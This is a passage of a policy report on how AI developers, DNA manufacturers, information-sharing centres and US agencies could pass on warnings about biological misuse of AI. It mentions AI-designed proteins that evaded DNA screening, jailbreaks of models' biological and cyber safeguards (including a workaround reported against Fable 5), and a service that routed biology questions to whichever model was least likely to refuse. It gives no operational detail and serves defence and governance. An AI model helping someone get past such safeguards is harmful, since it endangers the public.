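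Some of those upgrades may have been a response to the new results. If so, the developers again learned of a weakness before the public did and had time to work on it. The team also placed the sensitive data with IBBIS, so the access scheme now covers a second study.

The follow-up doesn't fully answer Diggans's concern because it reused variants from the original project. It shows that the repaired screening can handle a harder test based on older AI tools. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as protein design improves. They want software that predicts what a protein does instead of checking how closely it resembles known threats, but no such system is ready for manufacturers to use.

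Others have been working on similar access rules. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records suggestions for tiered oversight from a workshop on publishing computer-based biology, in which members of the Microsoft team took part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to set access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk. Their proposal would control access to the tools, while IBBIS controls access to data about a weakness in DNA order screening.

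### Could AI developers do the same?

The disclosure succeeded partly because a few organisations could protect many others. Four developers of screening software could repair their tools, and manufacturers could then install the updates. A small number of providers and countries also supply most complex synthetic genes. General AI models have no equivalent of shared screening software. Each developer builds its own safeguards, so a repair at one company may not work at another.

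The IGSC gave the team a list of whom to tell and a setting where competitors were used to discussing security. The Frontier Model Forum offers AI companies something similar, but its six members do not include several important developers.

Microsoft also had little to lose by disclosing the gap. The gap was in other companies' screening and the design tools were public, so the warning revealed nothing valuable about Microsoft's own products. An AI developer's warning about an unreleased model would reveal something valuable about its own product. Rival AI companies may also be less pleased to receive a warning than DNA manufacturers, because stricter biological safeguards may annoy the scientists who pay for their models, while better screening can reassure a manufacturer's customers.

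Ten months of silence was tolerable because so few people seem to be trying to order dangerous DNA. Diggans told Michigan Public that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. But people try to get past AI models' safeguards all the time. If a developer finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, an attacker may find it within days, so the companies can't spend most of a year perfecting a joint fix.

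The officials who gave early advice may also be harder to find now. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that staff cuts early in President Trump's second term depleted the White House's biodefence expertise, although by August 2026 the administration was working to strengthen its defences against biological attack. A company that made a similar discovery would need an official who could understand it quickly and knew whom else to call.

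Using coordinated disclosure for the capabilities of AI models in general would run into most of these problems. The method is much easier to reuse when DNA manufacturers can fix the problem an AI developer finds. If a developer discovered that its model could help someone get a dangerous order through screening, it could give the screening companies test cases and let them prepare a patch before telling the IGSC's other members. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help set up a regular route for reporting such findings, so that the next AI developer doesn't have to start by writing to a manufacturer's chief executive.

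## Cybersecurity sharing centres and the proposed AI centre

Microsoft's team could warn DNA manufacturers quickly because the IGSC already connected the manufacturers. Many other industries have a standing body for warnings about computer attacks, known as an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and the US government has been planning one for AI since 2025. An ISAC can hide who sent a warning, which would help with biological findings. It can also deliver the warning to hundreds of organisations within minutes, which could be dangerous with such findings. American law also gives companies much more protection when they share cybersecurity warnings than when they share biological ones.

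### How an ISAC handles a report

ISACs date back to *Presidential Decision Directive 63*, which President Clinton issued in May 1998. It encouraged the private owners of infrastructure such as banks and power grids to set up a centre that would collect reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. The centre would have no regulatory or police role. The directive suggested borrowing ideas from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had long exchanged information with private organisations. The directive described a single centre, but industries set up their own, starting with the banks' FS-ISAC in 1999.

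Membership is usually voluntary. Health-ISAC's members include hospitals, insurers, and makers of drugs and medical devices. For example, if a hospital receives a new kind of malicious email, its security team can send a report to the centre, where an analyst checks it and looks for similar reports from other members. The analyst then removes the hospital's name and any patient details, adds a Traffic Light Protocol label and sends out an alert. The centre can also send web addresses and file signatures in a form that members' software reads directly, so that the software blocks the attack before anyone opens the alert.

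Removing the name works well because hundreds of hospitals could have sent the report. It would do less to hide a frontier developer.

The analyst's other task, deciding which details to remove, would be harder in biology. Someone trained in network security knows to remove a patient's name and keep the malicious address, but would need a biologist's help to decide which details of a virology test were dangerous.

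A closer model is BIO-ISAC, founded in 2021 for the bioeconomy, which includes companies that use living cells to make medicines and materials. It deals mainly with attacks on their computers and laboratory equipment. In November 2021 it warned that unusually sophisticated malware, which it called Tardigrade, had infected biomanufacturing facilities. Vitali Kremez, an outside malware analyst, soon concluded that the sample was a version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing networks that criminals often misuse.

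Even if BIO-ISAC overestimated the malware, its early warning did little harm, because the factories had good reason to check for Cobalt Strike too. An equally hasty alert about a virologist could do much more harm.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies used to worry that telling others about an attack would lead to lawsuits or trouble with regulators. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act covers cyber threat indicators, which describe an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks the attack. Companies that share either of these under the Act's rules receive four main protections:

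- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against them for sharing or receiving the information, under the liability section of the U.S. Code.
- Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging the information for cybersecurity purposes.
- Government agencies must withhold it from anyone who asks for it under public-records laws.
- Governments cannot use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

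In return, the U.S. Code requires companies to remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat before sharing information. Private recipients must protect what they receive against unauthorised access and obey any lawful restrictions the sender sets. For information the Act covers, the duty to obey these restrictions gives a sender's label some of the legal force that the Traffic Light Protocol lacks on its own, although the section sets no penalty for ignoring the label.

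The Act creates no duty to share information, warn others or act on a warning. Companies are easier to recruit because they can take part without having to report what they find. However, a developer could also receive an urgent warning and leave its model unchanged without breaking the Act.

The rules for sharing with the government are poorly suited to biology. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that receives indicators and must automatically forward them to all seven of the Act's main federal recipients. These are the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Under the U.S. Code, officials can delay or edit an indicator in this system only through controls that all seven heads have agreed to, and those controls must apply equally to everyone. The health department is not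 one of the seven, though other agencies may also receive the information.

If a developer sends an indicator only to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, officials must still pass it on to all seven recipients as quickly as practicable. A developer that emails CAISI directly may also lose its protection from lawsuits, because that protection generally depends on using the Homeland Security system for electronic messages. The exception for messages to a company's own regulator about a cybersecurity threat does not apply, because CAISI is not a regulator.

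Under originator control, the agency that supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else sees it. For cyber threats, Congress instead chose fast sharing in 2015, because network defenders need to block an attack before it spreads. But a developer with a biological finding may want one office to assess the danger before anyone else hears about it.

### Would an AI biological finding count?

Under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2020), which Congress has since moved to another section, information qualifies as an indicator only if it helps describe or identify something like an attack on a computer system or a way of defeating its security. A cybersecurity threat must endanger the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information on it. A threat to people's lives does not qualify unless it also threatens a system.

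The table applies these definitions to the kinds of findings a developer might want to share, including the invented "class K" result. Its entries are interpretations, because the Act does not mention AI.

| Finding | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone broke into a customer's account to ask about pathogens | Yes | The intruder attacked an information system |
| A jailbreak gets past a model's biological safeguards | Arguable | The safeguards may not count as security controls |
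| A platform hides its users' location to evade a regional ban | Arguable | The access is unauthorised but may not harm any system |
| A model gives real help with class K | No | A capability is not an attack or a security flaw |
| A paying user asks suspicious questions about a virus | No | Asking a question does not attack the system |
| DNA screening misses a dangerous order | Probably not | The danger is to people, not to the manufacturer's computers |

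The jailbreak is the most important doubtful case. An indicator can describe a method of defeating a security control, and a developer could argue that its biological filter is such a control because it keeps dangerous knowledge in the model confidential. An opposing lawyer would reply that the developer built the model to answer questions, that much of the knowledge is already published, and that the filter protects the public rather than the computer. The second reading seems more natural. Even if a court preferred the first, a company's lawyers could not count on that when deciding quickly whether an engineer should send a warning.

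The Act may also not cover the evasion platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case. It excludes actions that violate only consumer terms of service or consumer licences. That exclusion might not apply, because a platform with dozens of scientific customers may have used business accounts. But Anthropic would still have to show that the platform threatened a computer system or its data, and Anthropic's main concern was what the scientists were studying.

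The Act therefore gives the most protection to some of the most dangerous information. A working jailbreak could reasonably count as an indicator, and if it does, seven federal bodies must receive it. A two-line message advising rivals to test their models on class K would be much safer to share, but there is little basis for protecting it under the Act. One advantage of falling outside the definition is that CAISI could keep the message to itself, though the developer would have to hope that the general exemption for confidential business information kept it out of public records.

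The Act covers biological weapons only in its rules on what officials may do with an indicator they have received. They may use it to respond to a specific threat of death or serious harm, including the use of a weapon of mass destruction. The Act would protect a company that reported a stolen account, and investigators could use the report if the thief turned out to be planning a biological attack. It would not protect the company for reporting a customer who planned the same attack from an account they had paid for.

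Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He would like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Including those attacks would help developers exchange information about model copying, as some already do, but not about biological misuse. For that, Congress would have to add biological findings to the definitions and exempt them from automatic forwarding. Without the exemption, a developer would gain legal protection only by giving up control over who saw the finding.

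### Antitrust law and rival developers

In April 2014, before Congress passed the Act, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission offered some reassurance in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies did not consider antitrust law a barrier to legitimate sharing, because information about threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. They would weigh each arrangement's benefits against any likely harm to competition, looking at what companies exchanged and how.

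This reasoning extends easily to some biological warnings. A description of a jailbreak or a new filter is technical and doesn't help companies raise prices. A test result from an unreleased model is closer to a business plan, since it shows competitors what a future product can do. The statement covers only cybersecurity and describes how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law. It wouldn't stop a company from suing developers that had collectively cut it off.

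The 2015 Act gives firmer protection, but only for information that meets its definitions. It does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive plans. A list of suspicious users could look like part of a customer list, and an agreement among developers to ban everyone on it could look like a boycott. Developers can reduce the boycott risk by letting each recipient check its own records and decide for itself.

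Developers that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently expects to challenge a particular plan. The department issued one in 2000 for an electricity industry plan to share cybersecurity information, and the 2014 statement drew on it. A letter about biological warnings could address difficult cases, such as test results from unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum has legal terms for its members, but a letter could also help developers outside it. A letter would not prevent private lawsuits, so the limited exemption now before Congress would give stronger protection.

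### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November, the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The Act lapsed again for a few days. President Trump then signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until 30 September and applied retroactively from the first expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

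A stopgap funding bill then moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The Act was therefore in force in early December, with less than a week to run. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, want a long-term renewal.

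Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal of the information sharing law only if it comes with new limits on government pressure on social media companies, an issue that has little to do with sharing threats. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to include the extension. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have less time to warn each other.

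The lapses seem to have done less damage than the groups' letter might suggest. Computer Weekly judged that the first lapse had only a limited effect on sharing, and Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change either. Companies that already trust each other can rely on existing contracts and habits. The original expiry clause in the U.S. Code (2024) also keeps protections in place for information that companies shared before the deadline.

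Newcomers to sharing have more reason to hesitate. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more, and Cybersecurity Dive reported doubts about whether firms that had stopped would resume for a two-month extension. A developer setting up its first channel for biological warnings is in a similar position, and its lawyers may see little point in designing the channel around a law that could expire before the channel is in use.

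### Participation and the quality of alerts

The Homeland Security programme for automatic sharing has struggled even with legal protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the programme mostly distributes indicators from government agencies, along with some that companies volunteer. Participants connect their security equipment to a server, which sends them new indicators without anyone having to read them.

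In *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024), the department's inspector general found that participation in the programme had fallen and its use was at its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators it shared dropped by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would supply information.

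A scheme can share less information without becoming less useful, because one good warning helps more than many outdated addresses. But the figures show how far a scheme with many recipients can depend on a few suppliers. An AI centre would face the same risk if one or two developers found most of the biological problems and the others mainly received warnings.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) used an economic model of firms that can protect themselves more cheaply by sharing what they know. The model predicts that firms will share too little unless something rewards them for it, because each is tempted to use the others' information while contributing little. Suppose a warning costs its sender $10,000 in staff time and legal advice and saves each of 50 other members $1,000. Members as a group gain $40,000, but the sender loses $10,000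 unless the others send useful warnings in return. A sharing centre could require members to contribute, but they may then fill the channel with material of little use.

Large groups can also lose their focus. In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman and colleagues studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that shared web addresses used in attacks during the pandemic. The group mostly collected information from existing industry sources, and its automatic check for false alarms often rejected members' own submissions. Only between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of the addresses on its list were related to COVID-19.

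Yet that small share was the most useful part, because existing detection systems had already identified only 25 per cent of the addresses related to COVID-19, compared with 58 per cent of all the addresses on the list. For biological warnings, the study favours a specialised group with experts who can judge an unfamiliar report. A general security centre might treat the same report as an oddity or lose it among thousands of phishing alerts.

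### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. It would share information across critical infrastructure about AI security threats, such as flaws in models and malware that operates on its own.

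In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that a draft memo on the centre was still under government review and that he knew of no completion date. He told reporters that officials were weighing several options and trying to balance government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. They also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, which could include the Frontier Model Forum's channel. The administration has not announced an opening date.

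CISA's part in the project has since become less certain. A new White House task force on AI has taken up related work, but Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that public discussion of the task force has left CISA out. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. Those reports would come from the victims of attacks, whereas AI developers hold most early evidence of biological misuse.

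AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add it, with CISA as the lead agency. Designation could give AI companies access to incident response services and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. The example of BIO-ISAC suggests that the AI centre need not wait for designation, since the bioeconomy is not one of the 16 sectors either.

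IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, thinks the government doesn't need a new centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that others, such as phishing, don't have their own ISACs. IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, and existing ISACs exchange warnings with each other. The paper adds that officials can already share any intelligence they have about AI threats.

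IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new centre, but its argument is convincing for ordinary cyberattacks. A bank that receives a convincing fake email needs to block it whether or not a chatbot wrote it. The 2015 Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, directs agencies to use existing sector ISACs as far as practicable when they share information. CISA (2025) has also published voluntary procedures for exchanging AI security information with companies and foreign partners. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments to explore how AI could improve those governments' defences.

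The argument is weaker for warnings about what a model can do. IT-ISAC's members need to protect their networks, and most of them have no way to test a frontier model's knowledge of virology or change its safeguards. The AI-ISAC proposed in the Action Plan would not cover these warnings either, because its mandate concerns AI security threats to infrastructure. Unless the final memo adds biological misuse to that mandate, a developer could join the centre and still have nowhere to send its most serious biological finding.

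### Discussion without legal protection

Recipients of an indicator may want to discuss whether the finding is serious, what it implies for their own products and who else should know. From 2006 to 2025, companies could hold such discussions with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it in 2025 and took 15 months to create a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

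The new council restores a place to talk but lacks the liability protection that companies valued most in its predecessor, CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Under CIPAC, executives could discuss incidents as a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

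The omission would matter even more for biology than for cybersecurity. The 2015 Act may still protect the technical information that two hospitals exchange about a piece of malware at a council meeting, but it probably protects none of a conversation between two AI developers about whether class K brings a novice closer to a weapon. In February, before the council existed, Andersen said that the replacement for CIPAC would allow working groups on particular topics. A group on AI and biology could bring together developers, DNA manufacturers and health officials, but the developers' lawyers would probably tell their clients to say as little as possible.

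### Adapting the model to biology

Wide membership is the ISAC feature least suited to detailed biological warnings. If a centre has 1,000 members and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a message, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. Most members couldn't act on the message anyway. A hospital, for example, can't repair a developer's safeguards. An ISAC could still send all its members warnings that would do little harm if made public, such as advice to look out for resellers that disguise where their customers are.

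Fast automatic distribution has a narrower use. Developers could use it to exchange lists of network addresses for something like the chikungunya platform, because such lists soon go out of date. But their systems should flag a match for a person to review instead of closing the account, because many customers can share one address, as the reseller's customers might in the orthopoxvirus case. Findings about biology should not be shared automatically, since someone has to judge how dangerous each one is and who can act on it.

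The independent analyst used in cybersecurity sharing centres is worth copying for AI. A small team that included biologists could receive reports from developers, remove hazardous details and ask the sender questions without revealing the sender's name to rivals. It could also notice when two companies had each reported part of the same problem. Developers would have to trust the team with information they wouldn't show each other, so it would need strong security and staff who didn't work for any developer.

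The 2015 Act also requires federal agencies to have procedures for promptly telling every recipient when an indicator they shared turns out to be wrong. Channels for warnings about AI and biology should adopt a similar rule, which would require the analyst to keep a list of recipients and send each of them the correction. A scientist whom one company had wrongly suspected would then have a better chance of regaining access at the others.

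## What government agencies pass to each other and back to developers

CAISI, a US government office, tests frontier models from several rival developers, often before release, and more than ten agencies take part in its taskforce on national security risks. A finding therefore has a clear route from a developer into the government. Its route from there to other developers is much less certain, and most of the measures President Trump introduced in 2026 concern cyberattacks rather than biology.

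### What developers hand to CAISI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

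Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do without first getting past its refusals. A worrying result shows what help someone could get if the safeguards failed or a thief stole the model, but it doesn't show that an ordinary customer can get that help today. Anyone who passes the result on should explain which version the testers used. Otherwise, a rival developer might wrongly assume that the safeguards had failed and search its own filters for a similar fault.

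The results can reach other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI's predecessor set up in November 2024. The taskforce's subjects include chemical and biological security. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories also took part. Members design tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

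TRAINS is a better group for judging a biological finding than the seven bodies that automatically receive cyber indicators under the 2015 Act, which do not include the health department. But its founders did not include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would respond to an outbreak, or the FBI, which would investigate a suspect. Either may have joined since, as the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

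The public description of the May agreements contains little about how results may be passed on. Evaluators from across government may take part in tests and give feedback through TRAINS, and the agreements are meant to support information sharing and voluntary product improvements. CAISI can evidently share results with other agencies and with the company whose model it tested. The description leaves open whether CAISI, or another agency in the taskforce, may tell OpenAI about a problem CAISI found in a Google model.

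Suppose CAISI runs the invented class K test on one model from each of the five developers, and three of the models give substantial help. If CAISI tells each developer only its own result, three companies can strengthen their safeguards, but the other two won't learn of the problem, even though their next models may well have the same ability. CAISI could instead ask all five to test for class K before every release, without naming a model or giving a score. Developers could permit this in advance by letting CAISI share the subject of a finding but not the test questions, the results or the company's name.

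Classified testing makes feedback harder because testers who judge a model's answers against classified information may be unable to tell the developer why an answer worried them. The agreements support such testing. Anthropic and the Department of Energy ran the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret setting in 2024, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which places technical experts in government jobs.

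The clearances that intelligence agencies require can take a year or more, so a developer can prepare by having a few employees cleared in advance. Those employees would still need something they could share with uncleared colleagues. If the testers wrote a tear-line version along with the full report, the engineers could start strengthening the right safeguard without learning the reason.

### Warning a whole industry without naming the sources

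An agency can combine confidential reports from several companies into one anonymous advisory, as an ISAC's analyst can. Unlike the analyst, it can add information from its own intelligence work.

Combining reports can make a suspicion more reliable as well. In the earlier illustration of one dangerous research effort among 35, a second developer's agreement raised the chance that a flagged effort was dangerous from about 12 to about 37 per cent. If a third developer independently flags the same effort, with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 20 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance is

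0.9³ / (0.9³ + 34 × 0.2³) ≈ 73 per cent.

Rival developers are unlikely to show each other the customer records needed for this, but they might show them to an agency. The agency shouldn't wait for three reports in every case, because all three reviewers would flag the real weapons programme only 73 per cent of the time. It could start a discreet inquiry after one report and reserve any wider warning for cases with more support.

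In an advisory on 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of illicitly copying American AI models through industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An advisory about biological weapons could also warn every developer at once, but it would have to be more careful about what it named. The accused companies are large enough to defend themselves in public, whereas a biological warning may concern a single virologist. Describing the suspicious behaviour could also help someone develop a biological weapon, while a description of how copiers behave could at worst help another copier.

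A public biological advisory could still be useful if it described conduct and left out the science. Anthropic has already published the main facts about the chikungunya platform, so an agency that had received similar reports from other developers could safely write something like this:

> To companies that develop or resell AI models: Several developers have found services that hide their customers' locations and send biology questions to whichever model is least likely to refuse. We expect these services to look for new suppliers. We ask you to review accounts that serve many life scientists. Most of these scientists probably do ordinary research, and we do not know the purpose of the rest. Security staff can contact us for account indicators.

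A company that has never heard from Anthropic could act on this text the same day. It doesn't mention a virus, a technique, an institution or the model that answered the questions. The indicators would go only to security staff whose identities the agency had checked, because publishing them would show the services which accounts to abandon.

An advisory about a model's abilities would be riskier. Even a sentence such as "several current models give substantial help with class K" would create an attention hazard, so an agency should send it to developers confidentially rather than publish it. If only one developer has reported a problem, writing "several" to protect that developer would be dishonest, but the agency could write "one or more".

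DNA manufacturers can't review AI accounts, but a version of the warning written for them could include a request to check whether a customer had given a false location or recently moved an order from another supplier.

### Four measures from the White House

Between June and September 2026 the Trump administration introduced four measures that affect what developers and agencies tell each other.

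| Measure | Does it cover biology? | What could reach other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | No, only cyber | Assessments of models' cyber abilities, "as appropriate" |
| National security memorandum NSPM-11, June | Not by name | Threat intelligence, for companies willing to take part |
| Testing framework, August | Unclear | Unclear, because the rules are secret |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September | Yes | Standards and good practice, through regular meetings |

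The executive order set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for the model, but it also tells officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, so one developer could learn something from a test of another's model.

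The order does not help with biology, because a model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The clearinghouse it created under the Treasury collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs.

The companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is broader. It gave the Departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology, including from copying. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. An attempt to steal a model with extensive knowledge of pathogens would fit the memorandum's purpose well, but a paying customer's suspicious questions about a virus would not. Such a customer also falls outside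 a literal reading of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

The memorandum also requires intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens US security, and calls for the State Department to plan how to share the findings with partner countries. A discovery that a Chinese model gave real help with a biological weapon could reach the British or Japanese government this way. The clause doesn't cover a similar discovery about an American model, although people in those countries may use the model. The memorandum called for a classified annex, which may go further.

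Neither document gives CAISI much to do. The order lists its parent body, NIST, among those to be consulted, and the memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department at all. The memorandum also rescinds the 2024 memorandum that TRAINS was created to help carry out. Horizon found CAISI's future uncertain in June, with reports that some testing might move to the NSA, while OpenAI and others argued for keeping it in a civilian agency. CAISI had also just replaced its director, who reportedly lost the job within four days.

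Intelligence agencies may be better placed to judge a biological finding, but a civilian office can talk more freely to developers and DNA manufacturers. The NSA's strength is in computer security, so it isn't the obvious choice for biology. Three of the national laboratories have both classified facilities and deep expertise in CBRN weapons. In 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named the Department of Energy as one agency that could test AI's CBRN risks. It may be best for the laboratories to judge the finding and for CAISI to remain the developers' point of contact.

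The cyber focus reflects officials' alarm that spring over the leap in hacking ability shown by Anthropic's Mythos model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects something similar to happen in biology soon. Others doubt it, because biological work depends much more on physical experiments. Horizon expects that different offices would take the lead if Ball is right. Officials who had never worked with AI developers might then be designing a warning channel during an emergency.

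On 4 August the administration showed a handful of companies the testing framework that the order had called for, but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. That wording could include biology, but SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

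Models that anyone can download appear to fall outside the framework. This would be a serious omission for biology, because their developers most need a warning before release.

The secrecy drew criticism from both sides of the debate over regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants firmer federal rules, called the framework a "rulebook" that doesn't work if only companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about overregulation, called it a de facto licensing regime. Both criticisms have merit. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but hiding the risk categories means smaller developers can't tell whether a biological finding should go through the process or whether they would be told about another developer's finding.

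The last of the four measures does mention biology. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

1. The developer monitors its models for risks that include biosecurity and chemical threats.
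2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

Each report goes to the developer's own board, and the commitment doesn't require the developer to share it with competitors or agencies. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and good practice. These meetings could be useful because they would include xAI, which signed the commitment but isn't in the Frontier Model Forum. They would still leave out Amazon and Microsoft, which are in the Forum but didn't sign.

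Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. As a modest next step, the signatories could agree that when an outside auditor finds a serious biological problem, the developer must tell CAISI and say whether other developers should check for it.

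### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model because the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a warning was serious. That warning was about cyberattacks, but a dispute over a warning about biology could easily end the same way.

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected users. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

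The Trump administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls on its latest AI models. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. By this account, the safeguards that justified releasing Fable 5 to the public did not work.

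Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak technique, which found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It acknowledged that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, but argued that recalling a model over such a narrow one would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

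The two sides may have been describing different evidence. A technique that finds only trivial flaws in one demonstration might find serious ones when a better attacker uses it, and the six companies may have seen more than Anthropic did. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in playing the problem down. But the government could check Anthropic's comparison with other models, and banning one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss details of the company's conversations with governments, so outsiders could not judge between the two accounts.

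In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government withdrew the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 for customers the next day. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other conditions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the letter referred to an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", so the government did not concede that its first judgement was wrong.

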